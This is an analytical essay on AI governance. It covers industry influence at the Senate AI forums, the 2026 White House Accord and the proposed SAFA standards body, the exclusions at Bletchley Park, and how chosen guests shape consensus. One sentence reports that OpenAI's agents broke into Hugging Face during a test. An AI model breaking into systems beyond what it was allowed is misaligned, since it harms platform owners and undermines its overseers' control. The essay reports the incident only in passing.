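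The ninth forum, on national security, is the best evidence of over-representation. Its 21 guests included two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union. Most of the others came from technology or defence, including the heads of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which sell to the military. Schumer opened by stressing competition with China and put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more public money for AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected that Congress should not throw billions of dollars at something nobody was sure about. There was little discussion of whether the government should be spending more at all, or of what the dangers were. The choice of guests and the opening questions probably affected what senators heard.

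Altogether Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. Miller's lists give the same total, though two people came twice.

### Stuart Russell and the people who answered zero

At the eighth forum, on extreme risks, Schumer gave each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to a catastrophe from advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people answered zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest". Russell was a little surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

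If Russell remembered correctly, this is a good reason to discount some of the testimony. But it is one man's account of a private meeting, and he was a leading signatory of FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. He also did not claim the reverse, that everybody with a financial interest answered zero. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both warned of extreme risks, each had someone at the meeting. It is also unclear whether the financial interest came before the belief, since people who think AI is harmless are presumably more willing to invest in it.

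The guests also discussed the opposite suspicion, that companies such as OpenAI exaggerate the danger so that Congress will pass rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Participants told Miller that the guests quickly dismissed this idea. Because OpenAI and Anthropic were present, the dismissal is weak evidence. But a critic who holds both suspicions would distrust a company whatever it said about risk. To decide between them, one has to examine whom the rules a company supports would burden.

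The forums made no rules. Axios (2023) reported beforehand that the substantive work would happen in the committees, and afterwards Rounds, another of the hosts, said it was time for the committees to step in. The hosts, who made up the Senate AI Working Group, then published a policy roadmap that listed the participants and linked to their written statements, so anyone can compare what the companies asked for with what the senators proposed. This record is much better than that of the drafting at FLI's 2017 conference.

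Schumer had promised legislation within months, but three years later *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) still described companies as filling a vacuum left by Congress. At the first forum, every guest, including the executives, had raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI. One could say that the companies wanted the vacuum, but that was not their stated position.

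Raising a hand commits a company to nothing, and some companies were meanwhile offering substitutes for law. Microsoft and Meta both had people at the forum on elections. Microsoft announced measures against deceptive AI in elections the day before the forum, and Meta announced disclosure rules for political advertisements on the day. Amy Klobuchar, who had sponsored bills on the subject, welcomed the announcements but added that "we can't just rely on voluntary steps". Microsoft had also endorsed one of her bills, so its voluntary measures were not simply an attempt to avoid a law.

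### Dumfries House, September 2026

King Charles III met AI executives on 17 September 2026, amid a public quarrel over whether to slow the technology down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for a slower pace after one of his researchers resigned with a warning about human extinction. The king asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026).

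King Charles met Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, at a meeting also attended by the British minister for AI. BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) reports that the king asked them to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the technology. Huang then repeated his view that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause.

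Judging by the reported guests, companies were heavily represented at Dumfries House. But the meeting produced no commitments, so they had no rules to shape in their own favour. The stronger objection is that the king asked the people whom principles would restrain what those principles should be. They also had private access to a head of state during a political dispute, which a trade union or a rights group would also have wanted.

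### The White House Accord

Twelve days later, on 29 September, President Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to lunch, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

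Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The pact has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it. But the text mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the terms legal force. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete.

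By signing, the companies promised to restrain themselves on terms they had accepted in advance, which is close to literally writing their own rules. Austin also points to a clause that seems to help them. For weeks the companies had complained that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, was the main obstacle to working together on safety. In the Accord, the federal government approves of their meeting regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which Austin calls "a soft antitrust waiver".

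The companies had asked for a clause like this, so its inclusion is some evidence of their influence. The clause could also be good policy, since two laboratories that want to adopt the same costly safety test need to talk to each other.

The companies were not in full control either. Before the lunch, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against any of them that tried to slow AI development. The morning after, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Trump soon appointed him to the task force that manages relations with the companies. Austin suspects that the administration will allow cooperation it likes and use antitrust law against cooperation it doesn't, above all an agreement to slow down. If Austin is right, the government was also shaping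 the companies' conduct, by pushing them to move faster. That fits poorly with the usual idea of regulatory capture, in which a cautious regulator gives way to a reckless industry.

### A standards body paid for by its members

Three of the signatories had a more ambitious plan. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for the most advanced AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

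Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies meant to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Under the plan SAFA would:

- support tests of new models by third parties before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
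- turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards;
- decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory.

The last of these matters most for the question of capture. The Accord calls for outside evaluators, and under the SAFA plan a body funded by three of the signatories would decide who may audit them. This need not be corrupt, but that would depend on who governs SAFA and whether it could discipline the companies that fund it.

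Austin's main criticism is that FINRA, the model for SAFA, works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and SAFA would have no such supervisor. The companies can answer that they first sought federal oversight and only later turned to a body of their own, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

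The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He had been a partner at a venture capital firm and then, until June 2026, a White House adviser on AI. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Such people are useful because they know the subject and have connections on both sides, but critics of self-regulation would like someone more distant.

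SAFA would define which models count as "frontier" and so need evaluation, which worries smaller competitors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports concerns in the industry that the standards could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly. The rules were not expected to cover Meta or many of those developers at first, so the initial burden would fall mainly on the three founders. It will be easier to judge whether the standards are a barrier once a cheaper rival has a model that counts as "frontier".

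### The case for dealing with the companies

Defenders of these arrangements point out that the companies know things nobody else does, because they have the unreleased models, the test results and the records of what went wrong. Richard Blumenthal, who had written a strict licensing bill with Hawley, said he would learn from any source willing to share facts that helped protect the public, and that testimony from technology executives had helped inform the bill.

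This is a good argument for listening to companies, but not for doing so in private. Blumenthal had heard industry witnesses at a public hearing the day before the first forum, and executives of Microsoft and OpenAI had testified to his subcommittee. Some facts, such as how to get around a model's safeguards, are too sensitive for a public hearing, but a committee can hear those in a separate closed session. The three-minute speeches at the first forum did not need to be private.

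Companies are also the only ones who can carry out many of the commitments. For example, only Google can add a safety test to its release process. This is a reason to give companies a say in what is practicable, but it doesn't settle who should choose the goal. Governments set limits on power stations' emissions, even though only the stations can make the reductions.

A stronger argument is that companies can reach agreement faster than governments. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, and the forums the Senate held in autumn 2023 had led to no general law on AI by late 2026. Six companies signed the Accord at one White House lunch. If the danger is close, a weak agreement this year may prevent more harm than a strong one in 2030.

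The historical evidence for this is modest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that private actors have rarely coordinated to reduce the dangers of a technology. It identified six cases somewhat similar to AI, including the 1975 Asilomar conference. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is salient, the industry is small and the government seems ready to intervene. AI in 2026 met the first two conditions well. OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a test, and a handful of companies led the field. The third condition was doubtful, because a government that threatens companies for slowing down gives them little reason to fear regulation if they don't.

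A fast voluntary pact can also exhaust the political demand for a law. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told reporters that companies and policy-makers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry. The public seems to want more than a new organisation. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. The Accord's outside evaluators partly meet that demand, but the pact does not legally require companies to use them.

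### Did company pressure change a text?

There is little direct evidence from the closed meetings that wording was changed. The most likely example from FLI's 2017 conference is the narrow wording on transparency, which Hibbard objected to. Companies had an obvious reason to prefer it, but without the rejected versions, outsiders cannot tell whether it came from Google's executives, academics or the organisers' first draft.

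The clearest case of bargaining over text at the Senate forums involved film studios. Several senators had drafted the NO FAKES Act to protect people against digital copies of their face or voice, and the actors' union supported it at the seventh forum. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association told Miller that his organisation was "working productively" with the sponsors' staff to change the bill's free-speech provisions so that the studios could support it. This was ordinary lobbying on a published draft by a named lobbyist who explained what he wanted, and anyone could check whether the wording changed.

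The strongest evidence that companies changed an outcome comes from outside the closed meetings. In 2026 the White House considered an AI regulator that government and industry would run together, and officials drafted an executive order. According to the anonymous sources whom 李 relays, the plan stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

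If that account is right, two executives helped to stop a rule that would have applied to their industry, which is capture in the plain sense. But the three laboratories planning SAFA had wanted the government involved, so the outcome was not a victory for the whole industry. Zuckerberg and Huang also made their case publicly, so admitting reporters to more meetings would not have prevented it. The president wanted AI to go faster and may not have needed much persuading.

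Meta and Nvidia later signed the Accord, a one-page document that includes no regulator. Comparing it with the draft order would be the best way to measure what company pressure achieved, but that would require the text of the order.

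## The objection that ethics researchers, workers and the Global South were left out

Besides the concern that attendees may have captured a meeting, critics object that ethics researchers, workers and people from the Global South were absent. They usually make two complaints. The first is that the absence was unfair, because people who will live with a technology had no part in discussing it while people who profit from it did. The second is that the absence distorted the agenda, so the meeting dealt with the wrong risks or missed important facts about the right ones.

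The complaint that leaving people out was unfair needs different evidence from the complaint that it distorted the agenda. To show unfairness, a critic needs the guest list and a reason why the missing people had a claim to be on it, while showing distortion requires finding something the meeting overlooked that they would have raised. The remedies differ too. A host could correct a distorted agenda by reading the missing people's research, but those people would still have a grievance. Inviting them all would not correct the agenda if the host then ignored them.

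### The scholars on Blue and Hogan's list

AI ethics is the field concerned with harms of AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. Blue and Hogan name six of its leading scholars as "conspicuously absent" from FLI's 2017 conference and from the signatories of both the Asilomar principles and the 2023 pause letter: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and Safiya Noble. They also name the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They argue that AI does most harm to groups already disadvantaged by race, gender and class, and that nobody at the conference spoke from that point of view.

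The list is poor evidence about 2017. Whittaker is in FLI's group photograph. DAIR could not have sent anyone, because Gebru founded it only in 2021. Some of the others were less prominent then than now, since the works by Noble, Bender, Gebru and Buolamwini that Blue and Hogan cite all date from 2018 or later. A list of participants also doesn't show who was invited but declined.

FLI also had ethicists and lawyers at both conferences, and Blue and Hogan themselves write that experts in law, ethics and philosophy attended the second.

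The charge of distortion is stronger because anyone can check it against the principles. None of the 23 mentions discrimination. The twelfth gives people rights over the data they generate but, as Blue and Hogan point out, leaves out the data others collect about them, an omission that an expert on surveillance would probably have noticed.

It is less clear that the missing scholars could have done much about it. Each principle needed 90% support, so six more people among roughly 150 could not have blocked one they disliked, let alone forced one through. They would have had more influence earlier, in the advance survey and the breakout groups, where a principle against discrimination might easily have found support. Outsiders don't know whether anyone proposed one.

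### The statement on the pause letter

FLI's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of ever-larger language models. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, rejected the letter on 31 March 2023, two days after it came out, and explained what they thought FLI was getting wrong.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them, and had proposed some of these themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas. Axbom (2023) quotes them as saying that such a letter was unsurprising from a "longtermist organization", but that they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had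 signed it.

Their main argument, given in the summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was that the harms of "so-called AI" come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Writing about "powerful digital minds" makes the software seem responsible and obscures the role of the company that sells it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told reporters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

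This statement makes it hard to count the four authors' missing signatures as exclusion. FLI had invited the public to sign, and the four refused because they disagreed. But they could fairly resent that FLI had used their research to support a conclusion they rejected. FLI could have learned of their disagreement by asking them.

The authors also made the empirical claim that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Bender later listed some of these harms with the sociologist Alex Hanna in Scientific American, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. These harms are real, but their existence does not show that worrying about extinction makes governments neglect them. The British government's AI summit in November 2023 is a better test of the claim, because there is a record of who came, what they discussed and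 what they promised.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, was about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would include "a small number" of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area". Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, charities and trade unions.

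Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was preparing the summit for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in early October that it would have about 100 places. Bletchley Park had limited space and he wanted a tightly focused discussion, so there would be "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that he intended to admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was meant to shut out their smaller rivals, and said the point was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

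On Monday 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose unions have 5.5 million members, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* quotes it at length. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They also called the agenda "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, when people were already being fired by algorithm or refused loans because of their postcode. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

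Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists many of the signatories, including Amnesty International, the main American union federation and the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. At least two signatories had places at the summit: Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry.

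A second letter came from people who were attending. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributes it to eleven organisations, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) lists seven organisations and five individuals as signatories. One is the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Buolamwini, who is on Blue and Hogan's list. Another is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so not all the signatories consider such risks a distraction.

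The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), published on the first day of the summit despite its title, asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, and make companies legally liable for harm. The signatories wrote that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". They also admitted that their letter gave "the perspectives of a limited few", because the government had invited only a small part of civil society. The communique describes them as based across the United Kingdom and the United States, and they asked for more voices from elsewhere.

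The second day was more exclusive. Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, told the leaders and executives present that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) is mostly about the concentration of data, computing power and capital in a few companies. Kak also said the companies' promise to let outsiders test their models would remain fragile until legislators wrote it into law.

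### Who got the places

The UK government did not publish its list of participating organisations until 31 October, the day before the summit, according to the update history of its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). The list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host. In the table below, the number of American companies is from UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), and the other figures are based on where each organisation has its headquarters. The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, including China.

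| Group | Entries | United States | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 22 | 4 (two Chinese, one Argentine, one pan-African) |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | 20 | 3 (two Chinese, one Nigerian) |
| Governments | 27 | 1 | 9 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Two countries supplied 35 of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, including 13 from Britain. Most of the 46 were universities, academies and think tanks. Seven mainly study or fund work on catastrophic risk, among them FLI and Open Philanthropy. At least six are known for work on rights and present harms, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. On this evidence, the government did not exclude AI ethics from Bletchley Park.

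The summit did exclude organised labour, as no trade union is on the list. Clifford's explanation accounts for the number of places, but not for who got them. Sony and Salesforce attended, although neither was known for building the most powerful models. So did techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, which builds none. The TUC, which does for workers roughly what techUK does for companies, was not there. Including it would have taken only one more place, and the limit turned out to be flexible, since about 150 people came in the end. The US Senate included unions in its private forums that same autumn.

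Whether this was unfair depends on what the summit was for. If it was a technical meeting about testing new models, a union had no more claim to a place than any other organisation whose members might suffer in a disaster. But the government presented the summit as the start of a "critical global conversation" on a technology that would change how people work. Since it gave places to employers' representatives, it is hard to see why it should have given none to representatives of employees.

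### What the delegates discussed and what they promised

The critics' concerns did come up at the summit. Governments wrote human rights, fairness, bias and privacy into the Bletchley Declaration, as Fortune pointed out. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks from frontier AI. They discussed biased data, election interference, and developing countries that will feel the effects of AI without the means to build it.

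The hosts wrote that summary and had an interest in making the discussion look broad. Cuéllar (2023) gives it some support in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, but he was hardly neutral either. His organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, had helped to prepare the summit. He recalls that some delegates urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Few denied that these issues were important, but the delegates disagreed about what to do.

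The promises covered less than the discussion did. Governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing frontier models before release and supported a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to study social harms such as bias as well as loss of control. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. None of these measures dealt with hiring, dismissal or surveillance at work.

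The chair's summary also lists eight more ambitious ideas for later meetings. The first is to give voluntary commitments a legal footing, which Kak and the signatories of the second letter had wanted. None of the eight is about the market power of a few companies, which was the subject of most of Kak's speech. So a critic who attended could get something onto the list, or at least agree with others who did, but could not set its priorities.

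A clearer omission was the people who label data for AI companies. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution researcher who attended and signed the second letter, told Scientific American that the main conversations left out the harms done to these workers, "arguably the most essential to AI development". This is a good example of distortion because the summit was about frontier models, and companies need these workers to make them. A union might have brought someone who had done the job.

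The absences probably don't explain most of the agenda, though. The government published the summit's five objectives, most of them about frontier AI, on 4 September, before it settled the guest list. Sunak thought that extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they materialised. Having chosen the subject, officials looked for people who had already thought about it. A host who sets the agenda first can add guests later without changing it much.

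*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) suggests that a government might prefer to focus on long-term risk partly because of the influence of American technology companies, and partly because 27 countries could agree on a vague long-term risk more easily than on copyright or election disinformation. If so, a broader guest list might have improved the discussion but weakened the declaration.

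### Counting the countries

Nine governments from the Global South were represented at Bletchley Park, but few other people from the region were. Hall and Ray call the region's non-government representation "middling at best" and offer a mundane explanation, which doesn't require any official to have wanted this result. Non-government participants learned that they were coming a month or less beforehand, when the average wait for a British visa was three weeks, and many would have had to find money for the journey.

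The most quoted figure on participation comes from an advisory body to the United Nations. For the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it took seven prominent initiatives and counted how many each of the 193 member states had joined. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and of the G20 (both 2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
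- a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the ministerial declaration from the following summit in Seoul (2024).

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the group of Western European and similar states.

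The figure of seven is partly an artefact of including the G7's own text, which no other country could have joined. The countries with a full score are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Without the G7 text, nine countries would have a full score, because two others had joined everything else. The more important figure, 118, would stay the same.

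The advisory body's other choices matter more. Its count left out regional agreements and the United Nations' own texts, including a recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, which has 194 member states, so a country could score zero and still be active. The count also gave every state the same weight, whatever its population. British ministers told the UK Parliament that the 28 governments behind the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population, which is plausible because China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria all signed. Most people therefore lived in a country that had joined at least one of the initiatives counted, even though most countries had joined none of them.

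The figure's main limitation is that the United Nations mainly counted endorsements of texts. A government that signed at the end counts the same as one that wrote the first draft, and researchers, unions and rights groups are not counted at all. The figure also does not measure closed meetings specifically, because most of the seven initiatives came from organisations with a fixed membership, not from hosts who chose whom to invite. People often quote the figure more loosely. A United Nations press release, cited in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, describes the 118 countries as "missing altogether", which is true of the seven initiatives but not of AI governance in general.

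### Signing and drafting

Research published in 2026 has turned from the number of signatures to who starts and writes the agreements. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for roughly the countries that others call the Global South. Okolo had been at Bletchley Park, and her co-author, Mubarak Raji, is a Nigerian lawyer. They object to inviting Global Majority countries to the "sidelines" of a meeting, or asking them to sign agreements "after they have been drafted", and want them to take part from the beginning.

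Okolo and Raji recommend giving Global Majority countries an early role, but one of their own examples suggests that taking part in the drafting does not guarantee that a government will want the result. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, yet by July 2025 no Global Majority country, including these five, had signed it.

Okolo and Raji also describe meetings that countries in the Global South organised themselves. In October 2023, weeks before Bletchley Park, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Chile and adopted a declaration on AI ethics. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration that followed. The Global South looks less passive in these meetings than in the United Nations figure. But the companies that build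 frontier models are based elsewhere, and a regional declaration gives its signatories little control over them.

For the same reason, more signatures would not bring much power. Simon Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher when it drafted its report, argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. A country could join all seven initiatives and still have no part in those decisions.

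The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, argues in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the growing number of high-level events has helped produce a system that marginalises many of those countries' priorities. It treats the New Delhi summit as an exception. It wants the summits to feed into the work of the United Nations, where every member state has a seat.

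### Focus, other forums and frontier states

Defenders of a meeting like Bletchley Park can reply that nobody can discuss every harm of AI in two days. This is a fair answer to part of the complaint about the agenda. Berg and Baltimore attributed the success of the 1975 Asilomar conference to its narrow agenda, and a summit that tried to cover extinction, loans, copyright and policing would probably have achieved little on any of them. The reply is weaker against the complaint about who was invited, because a host can keep the subject narrow and still invite a data labeller or a Kenyan computer scientist to discuss it.

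A second reply is that other forums deal with present harms. In the chair's summary, the British government mentions several, including UNESCO, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7's work on disinformation. The TUC and its allies also held their own forum in London on 31 October. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about which subjects were covered, provided the other forums have comparable influence, but the London forum did not have heads of government and the heads of the leading laboratories in the audience.

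It is a worse answer to the Global South, because most of the 118 countries were absent from bodies such as the G7 and the Council of Europe. Only the forums linked to the United Nations are open to nearly everyone. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes building the whole system around the United Nations, partly because no country can contain the risks of AI by itself. The report appeared under the auspices of the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, and China has long favoured a UN-centred approach.

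The most serious reply is that some countries matter more than others for some risks. If the danger is that a laboratory will lose control of an advanced system, only the governments with such laboratories on their territory can stop it. A small meeting of those governments may protect everybody, including people whose countries are not represented. On this view, the absence of 118 countries is regrettable but does not make anyone less safe.

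Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, dispute this without questioning the priority of catastrophic risk. All three worked with the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, and they take it as plausible that AI with the wrong goals could cause a global catastrophe. They observe that their own field assumes the Global South is marginal. When Open Philanthropy, its leading funder, was recruiting for AI policy in 2023, it preferred specialists in the United States, Europe and China. They give four reasons to think this is a mistake:

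1. Developers need enormous computing power to train advanced models, and some of it may be in the Global South. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
2. Companies train models partly on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Much of this work could take place in the Global South, which would give governments there something to regulate.
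3. Some developers publish their models for anyone to modify, so a dangerous version could come from any country with enough skilled people.
4. Developing countries have often influenced international rules, for instance on climate change and on patents for medicines.

The second reason seems the weakest, because a company can move such work to another country if one government becomes demanding. The first depends on where companies build their data centres. The third is stronger, since it requires only that powerful models remain freely available, and no agreement among a few governments can control what people elsewhere do with a published model.

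The fourth bears most directly on closed meetings. In the climate negotiations, many poorer countries took the view that cutting emissions would hinder their growth. Abungu and colleagues worry that these countries might likewise come to see highly capable AI as something they need for development and others want to withhold. An agreement to restrain such AI would then look like rich countries protecting their lead, and governments that had no part in writing it would have less reason to enforce it. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by contributors from eight Global South countries, also argues that including these countries makes international agreements more legitimate, and it recommends AI safety institutes in the Global South.

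If this is right, the absence of these countries distorts the agenda even by the standards of people who care only about extinction. But the argument is stronger for some countries than for others. Abungu and colleagues' main examples are India, Brazil and Singapore, and Singapore is rich. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) stresses how much the gaps in capability vary, and treats Pacific island states and Caribbean nations as a separate type. None of those states was on the Bletchley Park list. They are unlikely to host a large training run or determine whether a treaty succeeds, so the case for inviting them rests mostly on fairness, because they would share in a global catastrophe without having had any say in the risk.

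## The objection that a narrow circle took its own agreement as evidence

Organisers publish a consensus statement partly because readers will treat the agreement as a reason to believe the statement. Musk justified his $10 million gift by pointing to the researchers who had signed FLI's 2015 letter. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended the 2017 conference, signed the Asilomar principles for a similar reason. He thought FLI had carried out "something like a meta-analysis" of the principles that Stanford, the White House and others had already proposed (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

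A meta-analysis pools studies by different teams, and it would be worth much less if those teams had not worked independently. Critics say FLI's guests were not independent in this way, because the organisers chose people with similar views, the same few donors funded much of their work, and the guests had read the same books. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. This objection would hold even if the public had no claim to take part and no company had gained anything.

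Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. When organisers choose who attends, a vote at the meeting may not reflect what the field believes. Even an accurate survey of the whole field may be weak evidence for the claim if the same influences shaped its members' views.

### How the choice of guests can settle a vote

An example shows that selection has a larger effect than one might expect. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what happened at Asilomar.

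Suppose 30% of a field rejects some principle. An organiser draws 100 members of the field at random and adopts the principle if at least 90 of them support it. On average, 30 of the 100 will reject it, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 (the square root of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7). The principle passes only if 10 or fewer reject it, which is more than four standard deviations below the average. The binomial probability of this is about 1.6 in a million.

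If the organiser instead invites like-minded people, of whom only 5% reject the principle, the same vote passes about 99% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind or cheated. An outsider who sees only the 90% figure cannot tell which kind of meeting produced it.

An organiser can gather a like-minded group without intending to. People who find a subject silly tend to decline invitations to discuss it, and guests recommend their friends. Some Asilomar attendees were FLI grant recipients, whose work FLI had already judged worth funding.

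FLI selected the principles as well as the guests. It dropped every proposal with less than 90% support, so the published list would have shown near-unanimity however divided the guests were. Even a group that disagrees about almost everything can produce such a list, though it will probably be short or vague.

Physicists have faced a similar complaint. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the level of risk deemed acceptable in particle collider experiments, which some feared might cause a disaster, depended on the personal criteria of the scientists whom those in charge chose to consult. However sincere those scientists were, their criteria might have been unrepresentative of the public and even of specialists in risk analysis.

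*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces figures from a forecasting tournament that suggest how much the choice of panel can matter. Specialists put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 1%. The gap doesn't settle who is right, because the specialists may know more, and skill at predicting the next few years may not carry over to the rest of the century. But an organiser who invited only one of these groups would have got a very different figure from one who invited only the other.

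*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that everyone interviewed was already at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. Because it discloses this, readers can still learn how such people reason without mistaking their shared premise for a finding.

### Agreeing on a sentence

A vote can also hide disagreement among the guests. Dan Weld backed the "Capability Caution" principle, on the upper limits of future AI, but told the Future of Life Institute that the principle's apparent concern with superhuman AI was "a distraction" from nearer problems. He worried about job losses and the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income. He was also more afraid of a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than of a system deciding to do so by itself.

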